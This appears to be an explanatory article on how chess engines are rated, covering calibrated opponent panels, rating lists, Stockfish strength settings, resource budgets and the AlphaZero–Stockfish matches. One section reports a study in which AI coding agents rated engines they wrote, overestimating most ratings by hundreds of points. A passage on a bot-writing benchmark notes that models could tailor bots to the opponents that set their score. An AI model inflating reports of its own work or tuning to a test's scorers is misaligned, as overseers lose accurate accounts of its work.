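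Queen's final rating of 2697 can't be compared with the 514 of the version without its chess network to measure how much the network contributes, because that version had skipped most of the training. Queen learned first from questions about chess positions, then from explanations written by GPT-5.6-Sol, and finally from seven rounds of its own analysis, with Stockfish filtering out mistakes. The seven rounds were expensive, so Bhaskar and colleagues tested the version without the network before they began, and its 514 should be compared with the full program's rating at that point, 1782. They replaced the network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, which contains the same information about the position, and kept the earlier training the same.

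Even the comparison between 1782 and 514 is weak evidence, because 514 is the placeholder rating for a program that loses every game. A program rated 1782 would average only about 2.5 points from 32 games against these opponents, and would score nothing about 6% of the time. The puzzle results are much better evidence that the chess network mattered. Without it, the share of positions in which the first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%, so nearly all of the program's tactical ability at that stage of training depended on the network. Nobody has shown how strong the version without the network would have become after seven more rounds.

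Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen simply copies the chess network's move and adds an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move 53.8% of the time. This suggests it does more than copy, but disagreeing is easy when several moves are about equally good, so positions with only one good move would be a harder test.

A further experiment replaced the explanations from GPT-5.6-Sol with ones built from templates and Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation features. The resulting program was rated 2115 before self-improvement and 2497 after three rounds of it, compared with 1782 and 2346 for the original. Queen therefore did not need explanations from a leading language model to play well.

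### Weak opponents with strong names

Few people would be impressed by a win over a random mover, because its name makes the weakness obvious. A famous engine can also be a weak opponent if the tester runs it in a weak form.

The panel that Bhaskar and colleagues used contains four versions of Stockfish that differ only in how many positions the engine may examine before each move:

| Positions per move | Rating |
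|---|---|
| 10 | 1978 |
| 100 | 2085 |
| 1,000 | 2597 |
| 3,000 | 2838 |

A program could beat the first of these regularly and lose almost every game to the last, even though both opponents are Stockfish. Even 3,000 positions is very few for this engine. Bhaskar and colleagues let it examine a million when they used it to judge the quality of moves.

Difficulty levels can mislead even more. If Dragon's levels really are 125 points apart, its weakest and strongest settings differ by 3,000 points. Software sold to the public may also start at an easy level, so a tester who never opens the settings menu could be playing a beginner's version without realising it. A name can also make a program seem weaker than it is. Maia-1100 plays at about 1600 on Lichess, according to Liu and colleagues, so losing to it is weaker evidence of poor play than a reader might assume from the name.

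An old version of a program has the same name as the current one but is a weaker opponent. Stockfish 17 is clearly stronger than Stockfish 14, so a program that narrowly beats version 14 is probably weaker than version 17. Poor settings, such as too little memory or an unsuitable time control, can weaken even the latest version. Critics of AlphaZero's 2017 win over Stockfish made this objection. Researchers outside games face the same problem when they compare a carefully tuned new method with an untuned old one.

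## Rating a program against calibrated opponents

The engines in an opponent panel are called calibrated opponents because testers have already measured their strength. How far a program's rating can be trusted depends on how good those measurements are.

### Building an opponent panel

The tester starts with a rough guess at the program's rating and picks opponents rated above and below it. A few games against a wide range of engines will improve the guess. After that, the most informative opponents are those within about 150 points of the program, against which it scores between 30% and 70%.

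The opponents should also differ in style and come from different authors. Three settings of the same engine probably play in similar ways, so testing against them carries much the same risk as testing against a single opponent.

Next, the opponents play each other on the test machine at the time control of the test. Published ratings can't replace these games, because engines gain different amounts from a faster processor or a longer time control. The tester then picks one engine as the anchor and fixes its rating, usually at its published value. Finally, the program plays every opponent, and a maximum-likelihood fit to all the games produces the ratings.

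Suppose the author of Tinker, the imaginary program from earlier, picks three engines called Anvil, Bramble and Cobalt and has each pair play 400 games. Anvil is the anchor and keeps its published rating of 1200. Bramble scores 36% against Anvil. Cobalt scores 68% against Anvil and 79% against Bramble. These results put Bramble at 1100 and Cobalt at 1331, well below their published ratings. Tinker then plays 200 games against each engine.

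| Opponent | Published rating | Rating on the test machine | Tinker's points from 200 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramble | 1250 | 1100 | 142 |
| Anvil (anchor) | 1200 | 1200 | 112 |
| Cobalt | 1450 | 1331 | 78 |

Tinker's total of 332 points from 600 games corresponds to a rating of about 1250. At that rating, its expected points against the three opponents are 141, 114 and 77, all close to the actual results. Luck alone typically moves a 200-game total by about 7 points, so there is no sign that Tinker does especially well or badly against any one opponent. Checking for this requires games against more than one opponent.

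If the author had skipped the calibration and used the published ratings, Tinker would have come out at 1339.

If we treat the opponents' ratings as exact and ignore draws, the 95% margin is 29 points either way. But Bramble's and Cobalt's ratings come from a limited number of games, and including that uncertainty raises the margin to about 33. With only 50 calibration games per pair, it would be about 42. None of these margins covers an error in the anchor's rating. If Anvil plays 50 points better on this machine than on the machines used to establish its published rating, every rating in the table is 50 points too low on the published scale.

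### Public rating lists

Most anchors come from rating lists maintained by volunteers. Well-known lists include CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), CEGT (Chess Engines Grand Tournament) and the Swedish chess computer association's SSDF list, which dates from the 1980s. The maintainers of each list compute ratings from a large collection of games between engines, played under the list's own rules for time and hardware.

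The volunteers own different computers, so CCRL and CEGT scale the time limits to a reference processor. A tester whose computer is twice as fast gives the engines half the time. On CCRL's 40/15 list, an engine gets the equivalent of 15 minutes on the reference processor for every 40 moves. The SSDF instead lists the computer next to the program's name, so a program can appear twice with different ratings if testers have run it on two machines.

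One engine can therefore have several correct ratings. In January 2026, a user of the chess programming forum TalkChess noted that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list but 3600 on its slower one, and concluded that at least one rating was wrong. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, replied that the lists are two unconnected pools of players, and that each accurately describes the results within its own pool. Kominek also argued that fast games produce larger differences between engines.

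Suppose two rating lists, one for fast games and one for slow games, both anchor the same engine at 2000. If Stockfish is 1,800 points above the anchor in fast games, its rating on that list is 3800. If all rating differences are 10% smaller in slow games, Stockfish is only 1,620 points above the anchor there, and its rating is 3620. The two ratings differ by 180 points, even though each list correctly predicts the scores of its own games.

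You can't tell from a single anchor whether a rating scale is stretched or compressed. In *Real engine ELO*, Kominek ran a private round-robin tournament to compare Stockfish versions and tied the ratings to CCRL's 40/15 list through one engine, Gaviota 1.0. Ratings near Gaviota's should agree fairly well with the list, but ratings a thousand points away may not. A second engine with a known rating far from Gaviota's could be used to check whether the rating differences match the list's.

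According to Stockfish's documentation, comparisons between pools are especially difficult when some opponents are weaker engines of a different kind.

### Why an engine rating is not a human rating

FIDE ratings come from games between people, and engine ratings come from games between engines. The SSDF once calibrated its scale with games between computers and Swedish tournament players, when people could still win a reasonable share of them. Today's top engines have no such link to the human scale. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, compare these rating pools to separate communities that happen to use the same units. Ratings of 1800 from CCRL, FIDE and matches against a weakened Stockfish may therefore describe different strengths.

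The search-free network that Ruoss and colleagues tested on Lichess was rated almost 600 points higher against people than against programs. Another program might show a much smaller gap, so subtracting a constant doesn't reliably convert one rating into the other. A reliable conversion would need results from many programs that have played both people and other programs.

### Opponents with adjustable strength

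Using one engine and turning its strength up or down is convenient. Stockfish has two settings for this. The first, Skill Level, runs from 0 to 20. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the engine keeps track of several good moves and sometimes plays one weaker than the best, with a probability that depends on the level.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mixture of Masters* that Stockfish's levels do not limit its search depth, and that a weakened Stockfish can still search deeply but often picks the wrong move from its list. According to a developer's note in *Stockfish* (2019), each whole-number level also sets a depth. Either way, this opponent mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, and a program that is good at punishing mistakes may do better against it than against an ordinary engine with the same rating.

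The second setting, UCI_Elo, accepts a target rating between 1320 and 3190. UCI stands for Universal Chess Interface, the usual way for other software to control an engine. The setting uses the same mechanism as Skill Level, though it looks more precise. Stockfish converts the target into a skill level with a fractional part, then rounds it up or down at random. At level 10.3, for instance, it would use level 11 about 30% of the time and level 10 otherwise. The gap between whole levels can be large. In fast games, level 11 was about 143 points stronger than level 10.

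When the Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele introduced UCI_Elo in July 2019, he tested it in a tournament at a time control of 60+0.6. The commit message, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), gives the results for 17 settings and two other engines, sungorus and goldfish, with goldfish as the anchor at 2000. All 17 settings rated within 45 points of their labels, and 15 were within their margins of error.

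This showed that the settings were consistent with each other. VandeVondele warned that the connection to CCRL was weaker, because sungorus finished about 200 points above goldfish, compared with 300 on CCRL. The developers have since repeated the calibration at 120+1 and anchored it to CCRL's 40/4 list.

Other engines use the same option name for different scales. In the forum thread *UCI_Elo*, Rasmus Althoff explains that the scale in the CT800, a home-built chess computer, "isn't really calibrated to anything". Althoff started from the rating of roughly 2100 that the device had scored in standard tests for chess computers. The program also shifts the user's chosen rating by up to 50 points depending on the time per move, because people make more mistakes in fast games. This is sensible for a program meant to give amateurs an enjoyable game, but a tester can't assume that 1500 on this scale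 matches 1500 in Stockfish.

#### One setting, two ratings

Frisoni and colleagues took estimates for the skill levels from the official Stockfish repository. Acher and Jézéquel measured some of the same levels on an Apple laptop by having them play engines with CCRL ratings.

| Stockfish setting | Repository estimate | Acher and Jézéquel's value |
|---|---|---|
| Skill 0 | 1320 | 900 |
| Skill 5 | 2204 | 1658 |

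A program that scores 50% against Skill 5 is therefore rated as a strong club player or an average one, depending on which column its author uses. If two engines really were 546 rating points apart, the stronger one would score about 96% against the other.

The anchor list and the time control probably don't explain the difference. The repository's 1320 for Skill 0 is also the lowest UCI_Elo setting, which suggests that both come from the calibration at 120+1 against CCRL's 40/4 list. Acher and Jézéquel used the same time control and list, but their machine and opponents were different, and probably their Stockfish version too.

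The repository estimates come from games between Stockfish levels, and games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate rating gaps. That could explain only a small part of the disagreement. The gap between Skill 0 and Skill 5 is 884 points in one column and 758 in the other, a difference of only 126 points, so most of the disagreement is a shift of the whole scale.

Researchers have relied on these labels anyway. Frisoni and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on language models that play chess and found that only five estimated a rating, and no two of those used the same combination of rating system, type of opponent and number of games. Two of the five took Stockfish's official ratings for its skill levels as given. One of these played 1,000 games against each of six levels, which makes the random error very small but would not correct an error of several hundred points in the labels.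 A third paper first measured the levels against Maia, a family of human-like networks, on Lichess. Frisoni and colleagues warn that the official ratings depend on hardware, version, memory and time control, but they also use them, limiting Stockfish to 100,000 positions per move.

### Coding agents that rated their own engines

Acher and Jézéquel's June 2026 study shows how inaccurate a rating can be when a program's author also designs the test. Between February and April, Acher asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write chess engines. The agents produced 34 engines in 17 programming languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Acher also asked the agents to evaluate each engine's strength, but let them choose the method and gave no advice about chess programming.

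The agents set up matches against Stockfish for 30 of the 34 engines, usually at the very start of the work, and wrote their own rating scripts for 15.

#### The panel

To check the agents' ratings, Acher and Jézéquel built a panel of five opponents. Two were independent engines, Rustic and Asymptote, rated 1820 and 2150 on CCRL's 40/4 list. The other three were Stockfish 18 at Skill 5, 10 and 15, which were first rated by playing 200 games against Rustic and Asymptote on the test machine. The games took about an hour and gave ratings of 1658, 2004 and 2325, each with a margin of error of 110 to 130 points.

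The new engines played up to 30 games against each opponent at 120+1, from a common set of openings. To save time, a sequential test ended a match early once it was clear which side was stronger.

This procedure worked badly for weak engines. About a dozen won or lost every game, so the panel could give only a limit for their ratings, and some of these limits were too strict. Acher and Jézéquel take nine straight losses to Rustic to mean that an engine is rated at most about 1438. But assuming no draws, an engine rated 1438 would lose all nine games 39% of the time. Under the 1-in-20 rule used earlier for one-sided results, the limit is about 1660.

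They then had the engines play each other, and added 720 games against Stockfish levels chosen so that each engine's expected score was between 30% and 70%. A single fit to all 3,256 games gave most of the weak engines a usable rating. Three of them were rated 150, 267 and 404 points above their supposed upper limits. The error margins from this fit are probably too small, because it treats the ratings of the Stockfish levels as exact.

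Twenty-seven engines had an external rating, from 523 for one written in the database language SQL to 2096 for one written in Java. Most of the remaining seven were too weak or too slow to rate, or ran only in a web browser.

#### How wrong the agents were

Twenty-three engines have both an agent's estimate and an external rating. The agents overestimated 20 of them, 15 by more than 200 points, and underestimated the other three. The median error was an overestimate of 283 points.

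| Engine | Agent's estimate | External rating |
|---|---|---|
| Java (Claude Code) | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust, second attempt (Claude Code) | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| C (Claude Code) | 1997 | 1440 ± 193 |
| Assembly (Codex) | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| Ruby (Codex) | 920 | 1346 ± 72 |

The largest error, 1,078 points, was for the assembly engine. If its external rating is right, the engine would score about 0.2% against an opponent as strong as the agent believed the engine to be. The errors also change the ranking, since the agents' estimates placed the C engine above the Rust engine, but its external rating is more than 500 points lower.

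Acher and Jézéquel name three causes. The first is that the high UCI_Elo settings are weaker than their labels. On the test machine, the 2400 setting played at about 2050 and the 2600 setting at about 2150. An agent whose engine scored 50% against the 2400 setting would therefore report a rating about 350 points too high. The labels also overstate the difference between the two settings, which is 200 points by label but only about 100 in play.

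The second cause is speed. Most of the agents' matches allowed between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds per move, which favours engines with a simple, shallow search. Acher and Jézéquel report that the same engine can look about 300 points stronger at 0.2 seconds per move against the 2400 setting than at 120+1 against Skill 10. The opponent also differs between the two tests, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to speed.

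The third is the small number of games, typically 10 to 30 per opponent. This makes an estimate unreliable but should produce errors in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why nearly all the estimates were too high.

Acher and Jézéquel's reruns of the agents' original tests, covering 11 engines and 953 games, support this reading. Nine of the new results were within 150 points of the agents' first estimates, so those estimates weren't just luck. For the seven engines that had used UCI_Elo and had a definite rating from the panel, the rerun estimates were still 348 points too high on average. One agent had used Skill Level instead, and the rerun estimate for its engine was 195 points too low.

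In the reruns, the C engine scored 35% against the 2000 setting but 70% against the supposedly stronger 2200 setting. Acher and Jézéquel conclude that the labels are not in the right order in this range, and that more games would not help. But each of these matches had only about 20 games, and a difference this large would sometimes occur by chance, especially among 46 matches.

#### More games and better opponents

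The agent behind the second Rust engine was more careful than most. It played 1,200 games, 300 against each of four Stockfish skill levels, and estimated the engine's rating at about 1853 ± 25. It later recorded 1879. The pooled fit gives 1990 ± 57. The agent's small margin was misleading because it accounted for luck in the games but not for errors in the ratings assumed for the Stockfish levels.

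Acher and Jézéquel also criticise the agent's choice of opponents. The engine scored 80%, 45%, 19% and 7.5% against the four levels, and they consider the first and last matches largely wasted. They seem right about the last, which supplied only 11% of the information about the rating. But the first supplied about 25%, slightly more than the third, which they count as useful.

Bad ratings can also affect the engine, because the agents used them to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. To test this, Acher and Jézéquel ran a second session on the C engine with the same model and starting code. This time the agent measured progress in short matches against Rustic and Skill 10. The session cost about $30 and raised the engine's rating in the pooled fit from 1415 to 1798, mainly because the agent repaired a faulty table of positions the engine had already searched.

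The gain is real, but it is weak evidence that better opponents caused it, because it comes from a single engine and no comparison session received the same extra budget with the old test. The agent played only 14 games per match and did not notice the improvement, reporting that the engine was still about as strong as before.

### Fixing the scale at perfect play

In some games, a perfect player provides a natural anchor for ratings. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) sets MoHex's rating to zero, so weaker players have negative ratings. A program rated −50 would score about 43% against perfect play.

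Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. The snapshots played each other, with 1,024 games per pairing and half with each colour, to measure their relative strength. Only the best snapshots then played MoHex. They won about half of those games, and this result was used to rate all the other snapshots relative to MoHex.

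Zero means perfect play on every board, so it will not go out of date when someone writes a better program. The lower end of the scale depends on the board, because random play is further from perfect play on larger boards. A rating of −500 therefore shows how far a program is from perfect play, but not how much better it is than random play. This kind of anchor requires a perfect player, which does not exist for full games of chess.

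### A scale between two reference programs

A scale can also have two fixed points. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses such a scale to compare language models by the programs they write. Each model has one hour to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. A score of 0 corresponds to Four Gate Dragoon, the weakest of three simple demonstration bots, and 100 to Stardust, the best bot written by people.

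The September 2026 edition had ten models, each of which wrote five bots. These 50 bots, nine competitive human-written ones and the three demonstration bots all played each other six times. McPheeters fitted Elo ratings to all the games and averaged the ratings of each model's five bots. The Elo formula then gives G(R), the average expected score of a player with rating R against the 12 reference bots, and the benchmark score is

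100 × (G(R) − G(weakest)) / (G(strongest) − G(weakest))

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place. Together with GPT-6 Sol, they were clearly ahead of the other seven models.

The score is easier to read than an Elo rating because it shows how close a model comes to the best human-written bot. But equal differences in score don't represent equal differences in strength. Suppose Stardust's expected score against the reference bots is 91% and Four Gate Dragoon's is 10%. A bot that won every game would then score only about 111, so two bots far stronger than Stardust would get nearly equal scores, even if one were much stronger than the other. The scale would need stronger reference bots to separate them.

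The models could also play practice games against 12 bots while developing their own, and these appear to be the same 12 that define the scale. A model could therefore tailor its bot to the opponents that determine its score. Testing against reference bots that the models had never played would show how much of a bot's strength carries over to new opponents.

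## Matching time, hardware and memory

When testers say that two engines played under equal conditions, they usually mean that both had the same time on the clock. But testers could equalise other things instead, and the choice can change which engine wins.

### What to make equal

Most tournaments give each side a fixed amount of time for the whole game, as in chess between people. A program then has to be fast and divide its time sensibly between moves. Some testers instead set a time for each move, so the program doesn't have to divide its time. Under either rule, a program does better on hardware that suits it.

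Testers can limit the number of positions an engine may examine so that results don't depend on the computer. This favours programs that do a lot of work on each position, because they are no longer penalised for being slow. In a 2017 match played at one minute per move, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero therefore examined about 4.8 million positions per move, a limit Stockfish would have reached in about 0.07 seconds.

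A limit on positions also hides differences in speed. The Stockfish project switched off a shortcut that updates the engine's neural network after each move instead of recalculating it from scratch. The evaluations stayed the same, but the engine ran 46% slower and lost about 68 Elo points at 60+0.6. If both versions had examined the same number of positions, the match would have shown no difference.

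Search depth is an even less reliable budget. According to Stockfish's documentation, a depth of 10 would once have meant that the engine had examined every line of 10 moves, counting each side's moves separately. Modern engines drop most branches early and follow others well past the nominal depth, so the same depth can represent very different amounts of work. Stockfish 10 searches about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the starting position.

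Testing at a fixed depth can favor a setting that makes an engine much weaker in a normal game. One example is Stockfish's MultiPV setting, which makes the engine work out the best few moves instead of only the best one. Asking for two moves made Stockfish 97 Elo points weaker at a time control of 60+0.6, because the second move took time away from the first. At a fixed depth of 18, the same setting made it 46 points stronger, because the engine could take extra time to search the second move.

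Testers can use energy or money to compare different kinds of hardware. An energy budget favours chips designed for one job, which tend to do more of it per watt. A money budget favours mass-produced parts, and the result depends on current prices and on whether the tester uses the purchase price or the rental price. The tester can't use the purchase price if the hardware isn't for sale.

Two programs given equal clock time on the same computer may still get unequal resources. Many recent PCs combine fast and slow processor cores, and according to Stockfish's documentation, the operating system sometimes runs the engine on the slow ones.

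### Why a fixed time per move is not neutral

An engine that manages its own time moves quickly when only one move makes sense, such as recapturing a piece, and searches longer in critical positions. It can't do this with a fixed time per move.

Suppose each side has an hour for a 60-move game, an average of one minute per move. If an engine plays 20 obvious moves, such as recaptures, in 5 seconds each, it saves about 18 minutes. It can then spend nearly three minutes on each of ten critical moves. With a fixed minute per move, the engine spends the full minute even on a recapture and can't give a critical move any extra time.

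This rule gives both programs the same amount of time, but a program with time management has to give up that part of its design, while a program without it loses nothing.

### What more time, more threads and more speed are worth

The Stockfish project has played its engine against itself to measure how much extra resources improve its play. A thread is one stream of computation, and a processor with eight cores can run at least eight at once.

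| Advantage | Elo gain at 10+0.1 | Elo gain at 60+0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 threads instead of 1 | 327 | 179 |
| 8 times the thinking time | about 393 | 218 |
| 1% more speed | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The 393 is an indirect estimate. At 10+0.1, the eight-thread engine scored 41% against a single thread given eight times as much time, which puts it 66 points behind. Adding those 66 points to its lead of 327 gives 393.

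Running eight threads is worth less than having eight times as much thinking time, because the threads partly repeat each other's work. In another test, 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as a single thread to play equally well, so the effective speedup was about 32. Threads waste less work in slower games.

The figures for a 1% speedup apply only to small changes. Extrapolating them to an eightfold speedup would give gains of about 440 and 300 points, well above the 393 and 218 in the table.

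All of these advantages shrink in slower games, mainly because of draws. At 10+0.1, the engine with eight threads won 74% of its games and drew 25%. At 60+0.6, it won 48% and drew 52%. It lost fewer than 1% in both matches, so the single-threaded engine narrowed the gap almost entirely by drawing more games. With more time, the weaker side makes fewer losing mistakes. Extra search probably also changes the chosen move less often when an engine has already searched deeply. Openings that favour one side reduce draws and can preserve most of the gap, as they did in Stockfish 17's matches against version 14.

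A time advantage measured in very fast games therefore overstates what the same advantage would be worth in a slow tournament.

### Memory

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. Engines store the results of their searches in a hash table so they can look up a position instead of repeating the search. When the table fills up, new entries overwrite old ones, and the engine has to search the overwritten positions again if it reaches them.

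The Stockfish project measured this loss with version 15.1, relative to a 64 MB hash table at a time control of 60+0.6 and a 256 MB hash table at 240+2.4.

| Table at 60+0.6 | Elo lost | Table at 240+2.4 | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MB | none | 64 MB | 1 |
| 8 MB | 11 | 32 MB | 12 |
| 4 MB | 22 | 16 MB | 21 |
| 2 MB | 30 | 8 MB | 32 |
| 1 MB | 48 | 4 MB | 52 |
| | | 2 MB | 67 |
| | | 1 MB | 95 |

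The two halves of the table agree closely when the slower games get four times the memory, so the loss depends on the size of the hash table relative to the number of positions searched. A hash table of fixed size becomes a bigger handicap as thinking time increases. At 1 MB, the loss rises from 48 points to 95. The advantage of extra threads or time, by contrast, gets smaller as thinking time increases.

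More threads fill the table faster too. Stockfish's documentation recommends 64 MB for one thread at 60+0.6 and 512 MB for eight.

### AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish

In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had learned chess entirely through self-play and had beaten Stockfish 8. Stockfish had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none.

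Both programs had one minute per move. Stockfish ran 64 threads with a 1 GB hash table. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs (tensor processing units), chips Google designed for neural networks.

AlphaZero's score of 64% converts to a lead of 100 Elo points, with a 95% margin of 33 either way.

Silver and colleagues also reported 1,200 games against Stockfish that started from twelve openings popular with human players. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of 78 ± 10 Elo points. This estimate is more precise than the one from the main match, and the 24 losses show that Stockfish could win games. From one line of the Sicilian Defence, AlphaZero won 3 games with Black and lost 7.

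### Was the match fair?

Three days after the announcement, Chess.com published a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Doggers quotes it in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad called the result "not particularly meaningful" because of the time control and Stockfish's settings, and expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also wrote that AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

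#### Time per move

Romstad's first complaint was that the fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, though its developers had put a lot of effort into it. In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* (Lejeune), the chess programmer H G Muller replied by asking how much AlphaZero would have gained from a normal clock and an opening book. Nobody could answer, since AlphaZero had no time management yet and DeepMind had not released the program.

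#### Hash table

In the same thread, the Stockfish developer Gary Linscott called the 1 GB table "a pretty serious error". Stockfish was searching 70 million positions a second, and each entry took 10 bytes, so it could overwrite the whole table about every 1.5 seconds, or roughly 40 times during each move.

Muller thought the loss was small, at 10 to 16 points. The estimate used Muller's rule of thumb that an engine weakens only once it overfills the table tenfold, and then loses 5 to 8 points with each further doubling.

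The later measurements with Stockfish 15.1 support Linscott. Once the table was badly overfilled, each halving of its size lowered the engine's rating by between 11 and 28 points. Stockfish's recommendation, scaled up to 64 threads and a minute per move, is a table of roughly 150 GB, so 1 GB was less than 1% of what the engine needed. A shortage of about that size lowered version 15.1's rating by around 70 points, although in much faster games.

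A test from the time found a smaller effect. In *SF was more seriously handicapped than I thought*, Laskos had two copies of Stockfish play 1,000 games at three seconds per move, one with 128 MB of memory and the other with 1 MB. The copy with more memory was ahead by 43 points, give or take about 11. Laskos expected the effect to be smaller in slower games on more powerful hardware, where most results get closer.

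#### An old version without a book

Stockfish 8 was about a year old. According to an open letter on the Stockfish developers' forum, quoted in the blog post *Stockfish in a Straitjacket?* (2018), the latest version was more than 40 points ahead of it in fast self-play matches.

Stockfish also played without an opening book (a list of prepared first moves) or endgame tables (which give the perfect move when only a few pieces remain). *truth from zero* (2017) points out that it normally uses both. AlphaZero had no book either, but critics replied that its training had taught it openings. The games that began from twelve popular openings partly answer this objection, because both programs started from positions that many people consider sound.

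#### Adding up the handicaps

Vincent Lejeune, who started the forum thread, argued that a current Stockfish with a larger hash table, a normal clock and an opening book would have been 100 points stronger, enough to erase AlphaZero's lead. He added up separate estimates of gains that may overlap, and he did not allow for improvements that AlphaZero could also have had.

Laskos tested the improvements together by playing two copies of Stockfish against each other. One, standing in for AlphaZero, had 12 seconds per move, and the other had 3. The stand-in won 19 games, drew 20 and lost 1, a lead of about 170 rating points. Laskos then gave the copy with less time an opening book, endgame tables and a normal clock with the same total time. In this match the stand-in won 3 games, drew 35 and lost 2, a lead of about 10 points.

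Each match had only 40 games, but the difference is too large to be luck. Three things changed at once, so the difference can't be attributed to the clock alone. Laskos also warned that the book had been built to beat Stockfish, which probably exaggerated its value in a match between two copies of Stockfish.

The forum user shrapnel told Laskos to forget about Elo and look at the quality of AlphaZero's games. Rasmus Althoff objected in the same discussion that Stockfish had lost because it misjudged certain positions even after long analysis, so more time would only have let it calculate the losing moves more deeply. Gains measured against another Stockfish might therefore be much smaller against AlphaZero.

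#### Unlike hardware

The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura told Doggers that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop. He was wrong about Stockfish, which ran 64 threads, more than all but a few laptops can run. Jose Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international master, made a better version of the complaint in The Register's *Checkmate*. He said that engines in the TCEC all used the same processor, whereas AlphaZero had far more processing power than Stockfish.

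Outsiders could check very little of this. DeepMind published ten of the 100 games, all wins for AlphaZero, and declined to answer The Register's questions while the paper was under peer review.

### The 1,000-game rerun

A year later, DeepMind published new matches in *Science*. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which let Stockfish manage its own time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* lists Stockfish's other settings, which were those of the 2016 TCEC final.

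| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours + 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's threads | 64 | 44, on 44 cores |
| Hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tables | none | up to 6 pieces |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead | 100 ± 33 | 52 ± 8 |

The new score of 57.45% converts to a lead of 52 rating points, about half the old lead. The drop is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) incorrectly gave the new lead as 104 points and called the result roughly the same as before.

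The matches don't show how much of the 48-point difference came from the unfair settings. Slower games produce more draws and smaller Elo gaps even when nothing else changes, and DeepMind had also retrained AlphaZero.

AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 decisive games in the rerun, which leaves little doubt that it was stronger than Stockfish 8 under these conditions. If anything, the time control now favoured Stockfish, because AlphaZero managed its time crudely. It spent one twentieth of its remaining time on every move, however hard the position, so it used nine minutes on the first move and less than a minute and a half by move 40.

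The hash table was probably still smaller than recommended. If a game lasted about 80 moves, Stockfish searched roughly twice as many positions per move as in 2017, but with 32 times the memory. The table would then have been about a tenth of the recommended size. A shortage of that size lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by between 10 and 20 points.

Silver and colleagues tested the other objections in separate matches:

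- Against the newest development version of Stockfish from January 2018, which was close to version 9, AlphaZero's results were almost the same as against version 8, as Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reported.
- A version of Stockfish with a strong opening book won a substantial number of games with White but lost the match. AlphaZero had to vary its own first moves at random to avoid repeating games, and this cost it some losses.
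- AlphaZero also won from the opening positions of the 2016 TCEC final. Many of these favour one side, so both programs lost more often.

These matches address the complaints about the version, the opening book and the clock for the engines that existed in January 2018. McGourty (2018) notes in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish 10, which came out shortly before the Science paper, might have done better.

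DeepMind released 210 games this time but not the program. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, wrote in *Alphazero news* (2018) that the program was so closely tied to Google's systems that releasing it would take a lot of work, and that DeepMind had published its algorithms in detail instead. Others could build a similar program, as the Leela Chess Zero project did, but nobody outside DeepMind could repeat the match.

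### How many processor cores equal one TPU?

The hardware question remained open because no machine allowed both programs to play at their best. Stockfish 8 could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero needed them or something similar. AlphaZero's machine also had 44 ordinary cores, but Lai said most of them sat idle during play. Lai joked that if unused hardware counted, DeepMind could say it had given Stockfish four TPUs too, though that would be "a bit cheesy".

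Silver and colleagues write that a first-generation TPU runs a neural network about as fast as a Titan V, a professional graphics card, though the two designs aren't directly comparable. According to ChessBase, the Titan V performs almost the same as a graphics card that cost $1,200 in 2018. On that basis, AlphaZero used the equivalent of less than $5,000 of graphics cards, which is expensive for a hobbyist but far cheaper than a supercomputer.

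Counting arithmetic operations would give a very different answer, because four TPUs can probably do well over ten times as many per second as 44 ordinary cores. But Stockfish spends much of its time searching and looking up positions, which a TPU can't speed up, so only AlphaZero could use the extra arithmetic.

The time-odds matches offer a way around the problem. When Silver and colleagues gave Stockfish its full time, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of that time, and Stockfish won only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. The break-even point therefore lies between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1.

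Giving a program a tenth of the time is roughly like making its hardware ten times slower. AlphaZero would then have beaten Stockfish's 44 cores with the equivalent of less than half a TPU. This supports the claim that AlphaZero was stronger if its four TPUs were five times as powerful as the 44 cores, but not if they were fifty times as powerful. The results also weaken Althoff's objection, since the ratio of the programs' thinking times affected who won.

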